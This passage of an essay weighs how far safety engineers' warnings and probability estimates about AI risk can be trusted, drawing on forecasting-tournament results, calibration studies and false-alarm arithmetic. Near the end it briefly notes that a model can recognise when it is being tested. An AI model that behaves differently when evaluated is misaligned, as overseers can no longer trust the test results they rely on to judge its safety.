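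Hazard analysis offers no training in predicting what AI will be able to do, and people who do make such predictions have found it hard. A 2022 forecasting tournament included 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the specialists gave an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

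A safety engineer who calls a future ability speculative may therefore be making the same mistake as the forecasters. Engineers can avoid relying on such predictions by specifying the safeguards a system would need if it gained the ability.

### Engineers who study failures may judge better

Past failures could be a reason to trust safety engineers more, because the profession has learned from them. Also, most of the people who made the errors are not the ones writing about AI. John McDermid, for example, co-wrote both a catalogue of flaws in risk assessments and one of the main papers applying safety engineering to AI. It would be odd to trust him less because of mistakes he helped to classify.

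Some evidence supports this view. Rae and Alexander report that practice questions with feedback make experts' estimates better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches how often they are right. Knowing the results of the international study of nuclear crews may also have helped the analysts in the later American study, but their visit to the plant may have helped them too.

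However, accident reports give one-sided feedback because they leave out the assumptions that turned out to be harmless. An engineer who learns mainly from accidents may become better at noticing danger but also quicker to see it where there is none. In the table of imaginary analysts, this would be a change from the reluctant analyst to the eager one. The engineer's clearances would become more trustworthy, with 9% of cleared systems dangerous instead of 14%, but the share of warnings that are correct would fall from 67% to 47%.

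Engineers who have studied past failures are worth listening to about where to look for hazards. Their study gives much less reason to trust their probability estimates, because even a thorough knowledge of past accidents does not show how often future ones will happen.

### People trained to find hazards may find too many

In one study, experimenters included an unanswerable question among ordinary mathematics problems: if a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, how old is the captain? About three quarters of the schoolchildren gave a number. Ballantyne uses this to illustrate overzealous transfer, in which people apply a familiar skill where it does not belong. A safety engineer might make the same mistake by requiring the same evidence for an AI system that can do little harm as for flight controls.

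If engineers flagged 60% of safe AI systems as dangerous, like the alarmist in the table, their warning would raise the chance that a system is dangerous only from 20% to 27%. One of their rare clearances would lower it from 20% to 6%.

Nobody knows whether safety engineers are like this, because nobody has looked systematically for their false alarms. The ones who publish on AI may also be more worried than their colleagues, so it would be reasonable to discount their general warnings.

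The objection has less force against a specific warning that is easy to check, such as a warning that a test environment has an open internet connection. Each check takes little effort, even if most find nothing. Klein's "premortem" deliberately uses people's ability to imagine failures. Before a project starts, the team members imagine that it has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. Many of the reasons will be wrong, but the exercise brings out doubts that people might otherwise keep to themselves.

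Researchers could also start measuring the false-alarm rate for AI by recording engineers' specific warnings now and checking years later which were right.

### AI experts may have no better record

Trusting safety engineers less makes little sense if the alternative is to trust people with worse judgment. In the 2022 tournament, specialists answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate overall as superforecasters, and neither group's individual members did better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. The comparison favors extrapolation, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

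The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so accuracy on the questions resolved so far did not show whom to believe about catastrophes. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's report on a newer panel, found no systematic differences between the AI forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy, which suggests that profession matters little too.

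For long-range forecasts, then, the objection is correct, and a safety engineer's number deserves no less weight than an AI researcher's. Both deserve little.

On other questions, the two groups have different strengths. AI researchers can change a model's training and see within days how its behaviour changes, and this kind of feedback builds skill. Those who work for developers also have private test results. But their employers benefit when a system is cleared, as AECL, TEPCO and Boeing did, and the researchers usually have less practice at checking safety arguments for gaps.

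Ballantyne recommends that experts entering another field work with someone from that field. A safety engineer could list what must be true for a model to be safe, and an AI researcher could say which items the evidence supports. If they worked separately, the engineer might not know that a model can recognise a test, and the researcher might not think to ask who had checked the network connection.

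Averaging separate opinions is simpler and often works. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual one. Rae and Alexander explain that averaging helps when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. When everyone errs in the same direction, the average is no better than a typical guess. On AI progress, the specialists and the superforecasters both guessed too low.
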